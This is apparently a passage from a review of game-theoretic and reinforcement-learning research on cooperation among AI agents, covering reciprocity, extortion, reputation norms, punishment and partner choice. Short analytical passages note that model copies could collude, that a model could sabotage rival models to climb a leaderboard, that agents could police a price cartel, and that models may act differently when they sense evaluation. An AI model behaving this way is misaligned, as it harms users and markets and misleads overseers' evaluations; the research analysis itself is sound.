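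Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, show why these two comparisons can give different results. The one-third rule requires selection to be weak relative to the size of the population. If the population is so large that even weak selection outweighs chance, a lone reciprocator is less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, because it initially earns 4 while the other type earns 5. In either case, reciprocators replace the other type more easily than the other type replaces them, because 10 + 4 exceeds 7 + 5. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), the one-third rule applies to a very wide range of update rules, with some exceptions.

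AI agents that reciprocate may not need luck to pass the one-quarter mark. A company that favours reciprocity can release thousands of copies at once and start above that mark, at least in a small market.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat performs poorly when agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents using it have been cooperating until one defects by mistake, perhaps because a payment fails. In the next round its partner retaliates, while the agent that made the mistake copies its partner's last move and cooperates. They then swap roles every round until there is another mistake, averaging 1.5 per round instead of 2. The next mistake may restore cooperation or lead both agents to defect. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare mistakes are. Both agents still average 1.5, the same as if they chose every move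 by tossing a coin.

When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random in Axelrod's second tournament, the cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which has a procedure for escaping alternating retaliation, moved ahead of tit-for-tat but finished only tenth. Knight and colleagues consider this test somewhat unfair because the entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

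Generous tit-for-tat solves the problem by ignoring some defections. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with a probability equal to the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

where T is the temptation, R the reward, P the punishment and S the sucker's payoff. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, both expressions equal one half, so the agent forgives half of all defections. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the smaller value is one third, which is the setting Knight and colleagues use.

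With these payoffs, an agent can forgive at most half of its partner's defections without making defection more profitable than cooperation. A constant defector whose partner forgives a fraction g of its defections earns 1 + 2g per round. At g = 1/2 it earns 2, the same as a cooperator. Forgiving half of all defections still ends retaliation quickly, since an accidental defection leads to only one act of retaliation on average.

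The formula assumes a very long game. At δ = 0.8, a defector facing a generous partner collects 7 + 8g in total, which is less than the 10 from mutual cooperation only if g is below three eighths. Generosity also makes it harder to displace defectors. At the same δ, agents that forgive 30 per cent of defections must make up 79 per cent of the population before they can spread, compared with 25 per cent for strict tit-for-tat. A population may therefore need strict reciprocators to remove defectors, and more forgiving ones afterwards to keep accidental defections from ruining cooperation.

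### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which seemed to pose a serious threat to reciprocity. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that an agent using one of these strategies needs to remember only the previous round to force a linear relationship between its own long-run payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. An extortioner uses such a strategy to make its own gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of its partner's gain.

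For example, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice its partner's gain. If the partner cooperates every time, the partner earns 1.6 per round and the extortioner earns 2.2. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that always cooperating is the best reply to an extortioner, and that the extortioner then earns more than it would from mutual cooperation.

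Raising both of the agent's probabilities by 0.2 makes it always cooperate after cooperation and forgive one defection in five. This is a mild form of generous tit-for-tat and also a zero-determinant strategy. The agent now accepts twice its partner's loss relative to mutual cooperation, whereas before it took twice its partner's gain over mutual defection. The average payoffs per round in a long game are as follows.

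| | Partner is an extortioner | Partner is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is an extortioner | 1 | 1.67 |
| Agent is generous | 1.33 | 2 |

An extortioner paired with a generous agent earns 1.67 to the generous agent's 1.33, but against either kind of partner, a generous agent earns more than an extortioner would. Generous agents therefore spread whatever their initial share. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other, so extortioners earn less as they become more common. They can persist among agents that always cooperate, but only up to a quarter of the population.

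*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that a strategy can beat another head to head and still be driven extinct by it. Adami and Hintze matched a zero-determinant strategy that fixes its partner's payoff at a set level with Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that went well and changes it otherwise. With Axelrod's payoffs, the zero-determinant strategy earned 2.46 to Pavlov's 2. But Pavlov earned 3 against other Pavlov players, and it drove the zero-determinant strategy extinct from every starting mix they tried. When they let strategies mutate, the zero-determinant strategy evolved into a generous cooperator.

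Generous versions also did well in a tournament in which Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's field with the strategies from an earlier competition by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first and generous tit-for-tat came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

Extortion may work better against people. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that fixed extortioners did better than generous strategies against human opponents. This is consistent with the population results, because a fixed extortioner that never meets another extortioner avoids the pairing in which it does worst, and a partner who learns will eventually find that giving in yields the highest payoff. An AI agent with fixed weights that deals only with people could be in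 this position.

Researchers have since looked for strategies that are both safe from extortion and good partners. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes strategies that cooperate with their own kind but never let a partner outscore them. These strategies need to remember three rounds, and the paper argues that they are robust in populations of any size.

### Assortment and copies of one model

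Cooperation can also survive without memory if cooperators tend to meet each other. Let r be the amount by which a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's chance. Cooperation then spreads if

r × b > c

which here means r > 1/2. Hamilton's rule is the special case in which kinship produces the assortment.

Cooperation can spread with much less assortment when agents also reciprocate, a combination that *Evolution of Cooperation* examines. Suppose tit-for-tat agents are rare but meet their own kind with probability r. At δ = 0.8, they earn an average of 4 + 6r while the surrounding defectors earn 5, so they spread if r exceeds one sixth. A small cluster of reciprocators can therefore get past the one-quarter threshold without relying on chance.

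Copies of a cooperative model create assortment only if they meet each other more often than they would under random pairing, as they would inside a company that uses one model for all its internal agents. If 60 per cent of the agents in a market run on the model and pairs form at random, cooperators and defectors both meet a cooperator 60 per cent of the time, so r is zero. Fixed networks can have a similar effect to assortment in theory, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that this did not work for the agents tested.

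Cooperation can spread without assortment if agents recognise their own kind. An agent that cooperates only with its own copies earns 2 when it meets a copy and 1 when it meets a defector. It never earns less than the defectors do, so it spreads even while it is rare. Adami and Hintze tested agents that cooperated with their own kind and used the coercive strategy on all others. These agents displaced constant defectors once they exceeded 20 per cent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect such advantages to be short-lived, because other agents can evolve ways to counter the recognition, for instance by imitating the identifying mark.

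Recognition can emerge without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, researchers trained three strategies to succeed in small Moran populations. Two of them developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let copies identify each other. Whether copies of a language model would do something similar depends on how reliably they can recognise one another's messages and how easily a rival can fake the signs. Copies that can recognise each other could also collude against everyone else.

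The effect of selection also depends on whether users choose between models or between prompts. If they choose between models, an agent that gives up 1 point so that another copy of its model gains 2 raises the model's average, and the model spreads. If they choose between prompts, copies of the model with different prompts are competitors, so the same sacrifice helps a rival even though both copies have identical weights.

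### When harming a rival pays

So far agents have gained by defecting, but none has paid to hurt another. Selection can reward that as well. Suppose an agent's growth depends on its payoff minus the average payoff of its N − 1 rivals. If it pays a cost k to reduce one rival's payoff by d, its own payoff falls by k and the rivals' average falls by d/(N − 1). It comes out ahead if

k < d/(N − 1)

Biologists use the term spite for behaviour that harms both the actor and its victim. With two agents, an attacker gains a relative advantage if it gives up less than 2 units of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by 2. This limit falls to 1 with three agents, 0.2 with eleven, and almost zero with a thousand, because only the attacker gives up payoff, while all the other rivals benefit equally from the victim's loss.

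Helping has the opposite effect. An agent that gives up c to give one rival b falls behind by c + b/(N − 1), which is why cooperators in a population of ten lagged by 1.22 rather than 1 in the one-shot game. This also explains Nowak and colleagues' finding that reciprocity cannot get started in very small populations.

For AI, N should count the units that people choose between, and there may be few of them. If customers are choosing between three models, N is 3, even if millions of copies are running, and a model could gain by damaging a rival's results even if this considerably worsened its own. When an agent can harm all its rivals at once, lowering each rival's payoff by d and its own by k gives it an advantage whenever k is less than d, however large N is. Both results assume that selection works on relative performance, as a leaderboard does. Agents have no such incentive if customers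 judge each one only on how well it did its own job.

### Unconditional and conditional helpers among people

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, ask which kind of AI agent would make people cooperate more with one another. In their model, people and AI agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in a mixed population. The people sometimes imitate others who earn more, under the pairwise imitation rule with intensity β, while the AI agents never change strategy. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everybody. "Discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, whom they always recognise correctly.

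In a population with 100 people, Samaritans produced more cooperation than discriminatory agents when β was low, and less when β was high. A Samaritan gives people a cooperator to imitate, but defectors get a higher payoff from it than cooperators do. A discriminatory agent makes cooperation more profitable, but it never gives people a new behaviour to imitate because it always mirrors what the person is already doing.

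The large-population version of their model gives exact thresholds for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Samaritans bring everyone to cooperate if they make up more than 1 − exp(−β) of the population. This threshold is about 10 per cent at β = 0.1, 63 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. Discriminatory agents must make up more than half (again c/b) at any β, because cooperation earns a higher payoff than defection only above that share. Fewer Samaritans than discriminatory agents are therefore needed when β is below about 0.7, where people often copy somebody who earns less than they do.

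The advantage of Samaritans depends on people being willing to take an AI agent as a role model. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gives some reason to doubt that they are. Its experiment with 1,152 people compared selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents in games with communication, and only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did.

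The model also does not apply selection to the AI agents. If a share x of the people cooperate, a Samaritan earns 2x on average from its dealings with them, while a discriminatory agent earns 1 + x. The gap of 1 − x is largest when almost everyone defects and cooperative examples are rarest. Users who picked agents by their earnings would abandon the Samaritans at that point, so somebody else would have to pay to keep them running.

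## Mathematical models of reputation, punishment and partner choice

Direct reciprocity does little to sustain cooperation between agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. A travel assistant may book one night at each of several hundred hotels and never deal with any of their agents again. Cooperation can still benefit agents in such a market if they know how a partner has treated others, can fine defectors, or can choose whom to deal with.

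### Image scoring

Models of reputation mostly use the donor game. One agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose every agent starts each round with 1 unit and acts once as donor and once as recipient, with random partners. With c = 1 and b = 2, an agent ends the round with 3, 2, 1 or 0 units, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

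Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, proposed image scoring, in which an agent's score goes up by one when it helps and down by one when it refuses. In the version they solved exactly, only the last action counts, so a record is either good or bad. "Discriminators" help agents whose record is good or unknown, while defectors never help.

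To find out when cooperation is stable, compare a single defector with the discriminators around it. The discriminators all have good records, so they help each other and earn 2 a round. The defector keeps its unit and, once it has refused somebody, receives help only from donors who don't know its record. If a donor knows the record with probability q, the defector earns 1 + 2(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. This is less than 2 when q > 1/2, or in general when

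q > c/b

The condition for direct reciprocity has the same form, but the chance of meeting again replaces the chance of knowing a partner's record.

A defector also profits before it has a record, so agents must be active long enough for its later losses to outweigh that gain. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (bq + c)/(bq − c), where a round is one turn as either donor or recipient. With these payoffs, the minimum is 3 if donors know every record (q = 1), 5 at q = 0.75 and 11 at q = 0.6.

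Agents in a large market are less likely to know enough of each other's records. In simulations where about ten randomly chosen agents saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 but only 18 per cent of a population of 100, even though the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper gave up. A shared database would remove this limit if agents consulted it and its entries were true.

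### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

An agent that helps everybody also helps free riders, as *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* points out. Suppose agents play five rounds, donors know every record after the first round, and nobody defects at the start. Nowak and Sigmund's equations then give this sequence for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

1. Discriminators and unconditional cooperators all help each other and earn the same, so their shares drift, just as they do when tit-for-tat agents mix with unconditional cooperators.
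2. A defector arrives. Its payoffs are the same as against tit-for-tat over five rounds, so it does better than the others once the discriminators' share x is below 62.5 per cent.
3. If x is still above 52 per cent, the defectors succeed only briefly. They displace unconditional cooperators, the discriminators' share rises, and the defectors die out.
4. If x is below 52 per cent, the defectors take over.

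Defectors therefore do best if they arrive rarely, because frequent invasions replenish the discriminators, which can otherwise be lost to random drift during long quiet periods. An operator might use this by regularly putting cheating agents into a test market and retiring the agents that keep helping them. Quiet periods are more dangerous if checking a record lowers an agent's payoff at all, because selection then favours agents that don't check.

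Another flaw of image scoring is that a discriminator that refuses a known defector gets the same bad mark as an agent that cheats a cooperator. Other discriminators then refuse it and get bad marks in turn. Better information makes this problem worse. If 10 per cent of agents defect, Nowak and Sigmund's equations imply that 23 per cent of discriminators have a bad record at any time in a long game when donors know 75 per cent of the records, and 47 per cent do when donors know 90 per cent.

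### Norms that excuse justified refusal

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that avoid this flaw. A norm consists of an assessment rule, by which observers call a donor good or bad, and an action rule, by which donors decide whom to help. The assessment can depend on the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and the action, which gives eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule covers four combinations of standings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) describes the resulting 4,096 norms. Only eight, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and resist every rare alternative action rule. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, they do so even when the recipient gains only slightly more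 than the donor loses.

Stern judging and simple standing are among the leading eight. The table compares how observers judge a donor under these two norms, under image scoring, and under a stricter norm called shunning.

| What the donor does | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
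| Helps a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Average cooperation in simulations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The last row comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 100 agents with shared reputations, occasional errors and a benefit five times the cost.

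All of the leading eight let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its standing. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, show precisely why this matters by calculating what a good standing is worth. If donors help only good recipients, it is worth b under the four norms in the table, because it brings one extra act of help before the agent's next action replaces it. With b = 2, an agent that faces a defector under image scoring can give up 1 to help and secure a standing worth 2. Refusing defectors is therefore against its own interest, and without refusals nothing deters defection. Under simple standing, an agent that helps a defector gives up 1 and gains nothing, and under stern judging it also loses its good standing.

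Both norms therefore put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage whenever there are defectors to help. The disadvantage is larger under stern judging, where a cooperator loses a total of 3 instead of 1 each time it helps a defector. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.75.

The same calculation shows how many mistakes a shared record can contain. If observers assign the wrong standing with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises an agent's chance of a good standing by 1 − 2μ. Cooperation is then stable under stern judging or simple standing if

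(1 − 2μ) × b > c

With b = 2 and c = 1, the record can be wrong up to a quarter of the time.

Six of the leading eight require observers to know the donor's previous standing as well as the recipient's. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) proposes a simpler norm, in which observers use image scoring when the recipient is good and otherwise leave the donor's record unchanged. Learning agents may also be able to reach the more complex norms. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), simulated learners that began by always defecting could reach each of the leading eight strategies.

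"Good" in these models means only that an agent treats other agents as the norm requires. Among agents that set prices for rival shops, it could mean keeping prices high. Stern judging would then be an effective way to police a cartel, because it would give a bad standing both to a shop that cut its prices and to any shop that kept cooperating with it.

### When opinions conflict

In the models so far, all observers share the same opinion of each agent. If agents keep their own records, two observers may disagree about an agent, for instance because one misread a message. Under stern judging, this disagreement spreads. An observer who thinks a recipient is good approves of a donor that helps it, while one who thinks the recipient is bad disapproves. The two observers then disagree about the donor as well, and later about whoever deals with the donor.

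Let D be the chance that two observers disagree about a random agent, and e the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake in a given judgement. If both see every action, D changes each round to

D × (1 − e) + (1 − D) × e

This settles at D = 1/2 however small e is, so the observers eventually agree only half the time, as they would by chance. Everyone is then equally likely to see defectors and discriminators as good, and both receive the same amount of help, but only discriminators lose payoff by helping. Image scoring ignores the recipient's standing, so disagreement doesn't spread and D stays at e.

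The simulations by Pires and colleagues show the same reversal. A norm close to stern judging gave the most cooperation with public reputations and almost none with private ones, while a norm close to image scoring gave moderate cooperation in both cases. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that in earlier simulations with private opinions, none of the leading eight norms, which include stern judging, could maintain cooperation against both unconditional cooperators and defectors. One proposed remedy, used in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, is to replace the labels good and bad with a graded score, so that a single mistake need not change how an observer treats somebody.

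*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donor game for self-interested AI agents in which no pair meets twice. If only the donor and recipient see the donor's action, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. If the recipient can broadcast a message about the action, cooperation becomes possible when agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, however, because agents may lie or ignore the messages. Cooperation also collapses if the agents know which round will be the last.

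Agents may also notice when others are watching. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) compares "honest" strategies with "hypocritical" ones that cooperate only where many others can see. Suppose half of an agent's interactions are public and always seen, the other half are private and seen only some of the time, and unseen actions don't affect its reputation. With the payoffs used here, the agent gains by cheating in private unless others see more than a third of its private interactions. This matters for language models, which can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated.

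### Punishment and who pays for it

An agent that refuses to help a defector keeps what it would have given up by helping, whereas costly punishment requires an agent to give up some of its own payoff to reduce the defector's. Suppose agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and defecting against a cooperator earns 3. Some cooperators, the punishers, give up 0.5 to reduce a defecting partner's payoff by 2. If punishers make up a share y of the population, a rare defector earns 3 − 2y on average, which is less than a cooperator's 2 once y exceeds one half.

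But a cooperator that never punishes, known as a second-order free rider, benefits from this deterrence without giving up any payoff to punish. If 5 per cent of the population defects, a punisher earns 0.025 less per game than a second-order free rider. The gap is small, but selection acts on it as long as any defectors remain. Punishers can therefore decline until they are no longer a majority, and then defection again earns more than cooperation.

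Researchers have proposed several ways to sustain punishment, each with a drawback. Agents can punish those who fail to punish, but this also takes resources that someone must supply. They can contribute to a common enforcement fund in advance, which exposes non-contributors even when nobody is defecting, but they must then keep contributing during those periods. In models where agents can sit out the game for a modest guaranteed payoff, abstainers displace defectors and give punishers a chance to spread, but there are periods with little cooperation.

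Another option is to give punishers a good reputation. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, found that this can keep cooperation stable but that populations usually do better by just withholding help. The donor game with a shared record shows why. If the record is wrong 30 per cent of the time, refusal alone no longer deters defection, because 0.4 × 2 is less than 1. If donors also pay 0.5 to impose a fine of 1 on agents with bad records, a good standing is worth 3, and cooperation is stable because 0.4 × 3 is more than 1. But at any moment 30 per cent of agents have an undeserved bad record, and others fine them for it. The average payoff is 1.25 a round, compared with 1 if everybody defected. If the record is wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time, even the smallest fine that deters defection, at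 the same ratio of cost to fine, leaves agents worse off than if everybody defected.

These models also assume that only defectors get punished. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports experiments with people in 16 cities, in which some participants punished others for contributing more than they did. In some cities this was common enough to cancel the benefit of punishment. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) found that punishment no longer increased cooperation in an evolutionary model that allowed every kind of punishment.

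Selection on relative performance gives defectors a reason to reduce their rivals' payoffs, even at some loss to themselves. An agent that gives up 0.5 of its own payoff to reduce one rival's by 2 increases its lead over its average rival if fewer than five agents are competing, including itself. A marketplace creates this option if it lets any agent file complaints that cost the target money and nobody checks them.

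### Choosing and leaving partners

Most reputation models pair each donor with a random recipient, whom the donor can only help or refuse. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) instead lets donors choose whom to help in their group. A donor can then avoid helping a defector and keep its own good reputation by helping someone else. With random pairing, image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection in this model, but with partner choice, cooperation was almost maximal.

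Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein introduced the term "biological market" in the 1990s for a population in which individuals choose their partners. Traders compete to be chosen by offering more, and how much they have to offer depends on supply and demand. An agent can insist on good treatment if it has many possible partners, but not if it depends on a single supplier. Customers who can switch sellers benefit from this competition, but sellers who can choose which rivals to work with can exclude the ones that undercut them.

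Even without a public record, an agent can leave a partner that has cheated it. Suppose cooperators stay together and earn 2 a round, while a cheat earns 3 once before its partner leaves. If the cheat finds a new cooperator at once, it earns 3 every round and does better than the cooperators. If it has to spend one round idle between partners, earning nothing, it averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and does worse. If an idle agent instead keeps the 1 unit it starts each round with, the cheat averages 2 and ties with the cooperators, so it takes more than one idle round to deter cheating.

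Cheats can do less well than this even when re-entry is immediate, because they are overrepresented among agents looking for partners. Suppose 10 per cent of agents are cheats, and 5 per cent of cooperative pairs break up each round for innocent reasons. Cheats then make up 53 per cent of the agents looking for partners. They average 1.95 a round, only slightly more than the cooperators' 1.89. Their share of the population stops growing at about 12 per cent, so in this example leaving bad partners limits cheating but does not eliminate it.

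### Cheap new identities

Nowak and Sigmund's rule is to trust strangers, so a defector can escape its bad record by taking a new name after every refusal. This makes q, the probability that a player knows its partner's record, effectively zero for defectors, however good the database is.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem for people on the internet. If new names are free, the natural defence is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves, and the paper showed that no other arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers are therefore distrusted at first too (the paper calls this paying "dues"), because they look the same as returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick suggested charging for names, or having a trusted intermediary issue each person a single name that cannot be replaced but doesn't reveal who holds it.

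With these payoffs, a cheat that takes a new name every round gains 1 more than a cooperator, so the dues for each name must exceed 1 to deter it. Dues of 1.5 reduce the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1.5. An honest agent pays them only once, which averages 0.015 a round if it keeps its name for a hundred rounds but 0.3 if it lasts only five. Dues are therefore a heavy burden on agents created for a single task. The record could instead belong to the company that runs the agents, but then one bad agent would harm the reputation of all the others.

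### What to check in AI agents

The models make assumptions about observation, identity and cost that may or may not hold in a given market.

| Model | Observation | Identity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Donors know a partner's last action in more than c/b of meetings | A bad record stays with the agent | Checking a record is free |
| Leading eight | Everyone shares one record of each agent's standing | A bad record stays with the agent | Judging others is free |
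| Costly punishment | Punishers can tell who defected | The offender cannot escape the fine | Something repays punishers for the expense |
| Partner choice | Agents notice when a partner cheats them | A dropped cheat cannot return under a new name | Finding a new partner costs a cheat more than it gained |

Researchers could use transaction logs to measure how often agents look up a partner's record and act on it. This would estimate q better than the number of records in the database. To test whether opinions are shared, they could give several agents the same history and check whether they judge the same partners to be good. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that observers, like donors, may not know the reputations of the agents they are judging, so some of these histories should have gaps.

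An AI agent can also change its behaviour while keeping its name, whereas in most of these models an agent follows one strategy for as long as its record lasts. A company can replace the model or prompt behind an agent at any time, and the new version inherits the old one's good record. Unless the record shows such changes, q should count only the meetings in which a partner knows how the current version behaves.

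## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to find its own strategy, whereas in the mathematical models the researcher chooses the strategies and selection determines which of them spread. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought higher rewards. The experimenter sets the rewards and decides which agents meet. If changing one of these conditions consistently changes how much the agents cooperate across repeated runs, that condition is the cause.

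### Training as selection among actions

A learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many training methods compare an action's payoff with the agent's average payoff. The difference is the action's advantage, and actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and its partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating earns 2q, defecting earns 2q + 1, and the agent's average is 2q + 1 − p. Cooperation therefore has an advantage of −(1 − p), whatever the partner does. If an action's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the advantage, then

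rate of change of p = −p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation for the same game, with one agent's probability of cooperating, p, in place of the share of cooperators. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts the parameters that determine p in small steps, moves p in the same direction but more slowly near 0 and 1. Two independent learners therefore both learn to defect.

Repeating the game should help, since a partner can then retaliate, but independent learners usually fail here too. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability d after it defects. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and brings 2(a − d) in the next round, so it pays only if

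γ × (a − d) > 1/2

where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round. An untrained partner hardly reacts to anything, so a and d are close together. Even if both were drawn at random between 0 and 1, only 11 per cent of partners would meet the condition at γ = 0.96. Both learners therefore tend to start defecting before either has learned to retaliate.

Training a population of agents adds selection between agents to the learning within each one. In population-based training, the system regularly replaces the weights of low-scoring agents with copies from high-scoring ones, and makes small random changes to some settings. This selection can favour different behaviour from the actions that each agent's learning reinforces if the two processes use different scores.

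### Scarcity and aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) modelled social dilemmas as simple video games instead of payoff tables. In a sequential social dilemma, no single move counts as cooperating or defecting, and agents have to learn to do either through many small steps.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is that the agent can collect apples without competition. Researchers trained agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long removal lasted. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removal lasted longer. They rarely fired when apples were plentiful.

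Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from the peaceful settings with agents from the aggressive ones and recorded the scores. Most of the payoff tables that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one against either type of opponent. The agents that had become peaceful because of abundance had not learned to deal with an exploiter.

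The experiments also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. If this carries over to stronger AI agents, the effect of greater capability on cooperation will depend on whether exploiting others or working with them takes more skill.

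Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, which the theory of reciprocity would not predict. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. A long time horizon favours cooperation when partners retaliate, but it also makes it worthwhile to remove them.

### Learners that anticipate a partner's learning

An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped this assumption. Their method, LOLA, makes an agent consider what it will earn after its partner's next learning step. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected long-run returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of their policies. Agent 1 changes its parameters by

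α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where α and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a quantity changes with θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much agent 1 gains from agent 2's changes. Agent 1 therefore moves towards policies that teach its partner to behave in ways that benefit agent 1. Retaliation is one such policy, since a partner that loses by defecting learns to cooperate.

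"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) tests pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 3 to all the payoffs makes them 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. On this scale, naive learners paired with each other averaged 1.02 per round over 50 training runs. LOLA agents paired with each other averaged 1.94, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat.

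| | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns naively | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Agent uses LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 |

LOLA earns more against either kind of partner. If selection acted on these payoffs, LOLA would spread from any starting share, whereas tit-for-tat spreads among constant defectors only once its share passes a threshold. LOLA also did well against unfamiliar partners, earning the highest average return in a tournament against several other learning algorithms.

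A learner that anticipated LOLA's own updates earned only 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 another LOLA agent would have earned, so there was no incentive to anticipate those updates. But Foerster and colleagues tested only rivals that learn in small steps and left open whether a wider search would find a way to exploit LOLA.

The method's main weakness is that it needs the partner's parameters, which a competing company would be unlikely to share. The researchers used the Coin Game to measure the effect of estimating them instead. In this game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is in the partner's colour. Leaving such a coin alone is therefore the familiar trade-off of giving up 1 point to save the partner 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when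 they knew each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent because a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false whenever the partner also uses LOLA. Each agent then tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it.

### Evolving a motive to cooperate

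LOLA changes how agents learn, whereas *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses evolution to shape their intrinsic motivations. In the game Cleanup, five agents collect apples that grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river nearby. Agents get no reward for cleaning and cannot pick apples while they do it.

Each of the 50 agents learned from the apples it collected plus an internal reward. A very small neural network, the "reward network", calculated this reward from how well all five players in a game had recently done. The agents learned quickly, while evolution slowly changed the reward networks. The researchers varied which agents played together and which score determined whether a reward network spread.

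| Who plays together | Reward network | Score that selects it | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | – | About 0 |
| Random agents | One per agent | The agent's own | About 0 |
| Agents that clean equally often | None | – | About 0 |
| Agents that clean equally often | One per agent | The agent's own | High |
| Random agents | One shared by all five | The whole group's | High |

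Cooperation needed both assortment and a heritable motive. The second row shows that a capacity for social motives does not help if selection acts on individual scores in random groups, because the motives then evolve to be selfish. The third row shows that assortment alone was not enough either, presumably because sorting agents by how much they clean does little if no inherited motive makes some of them clean more.

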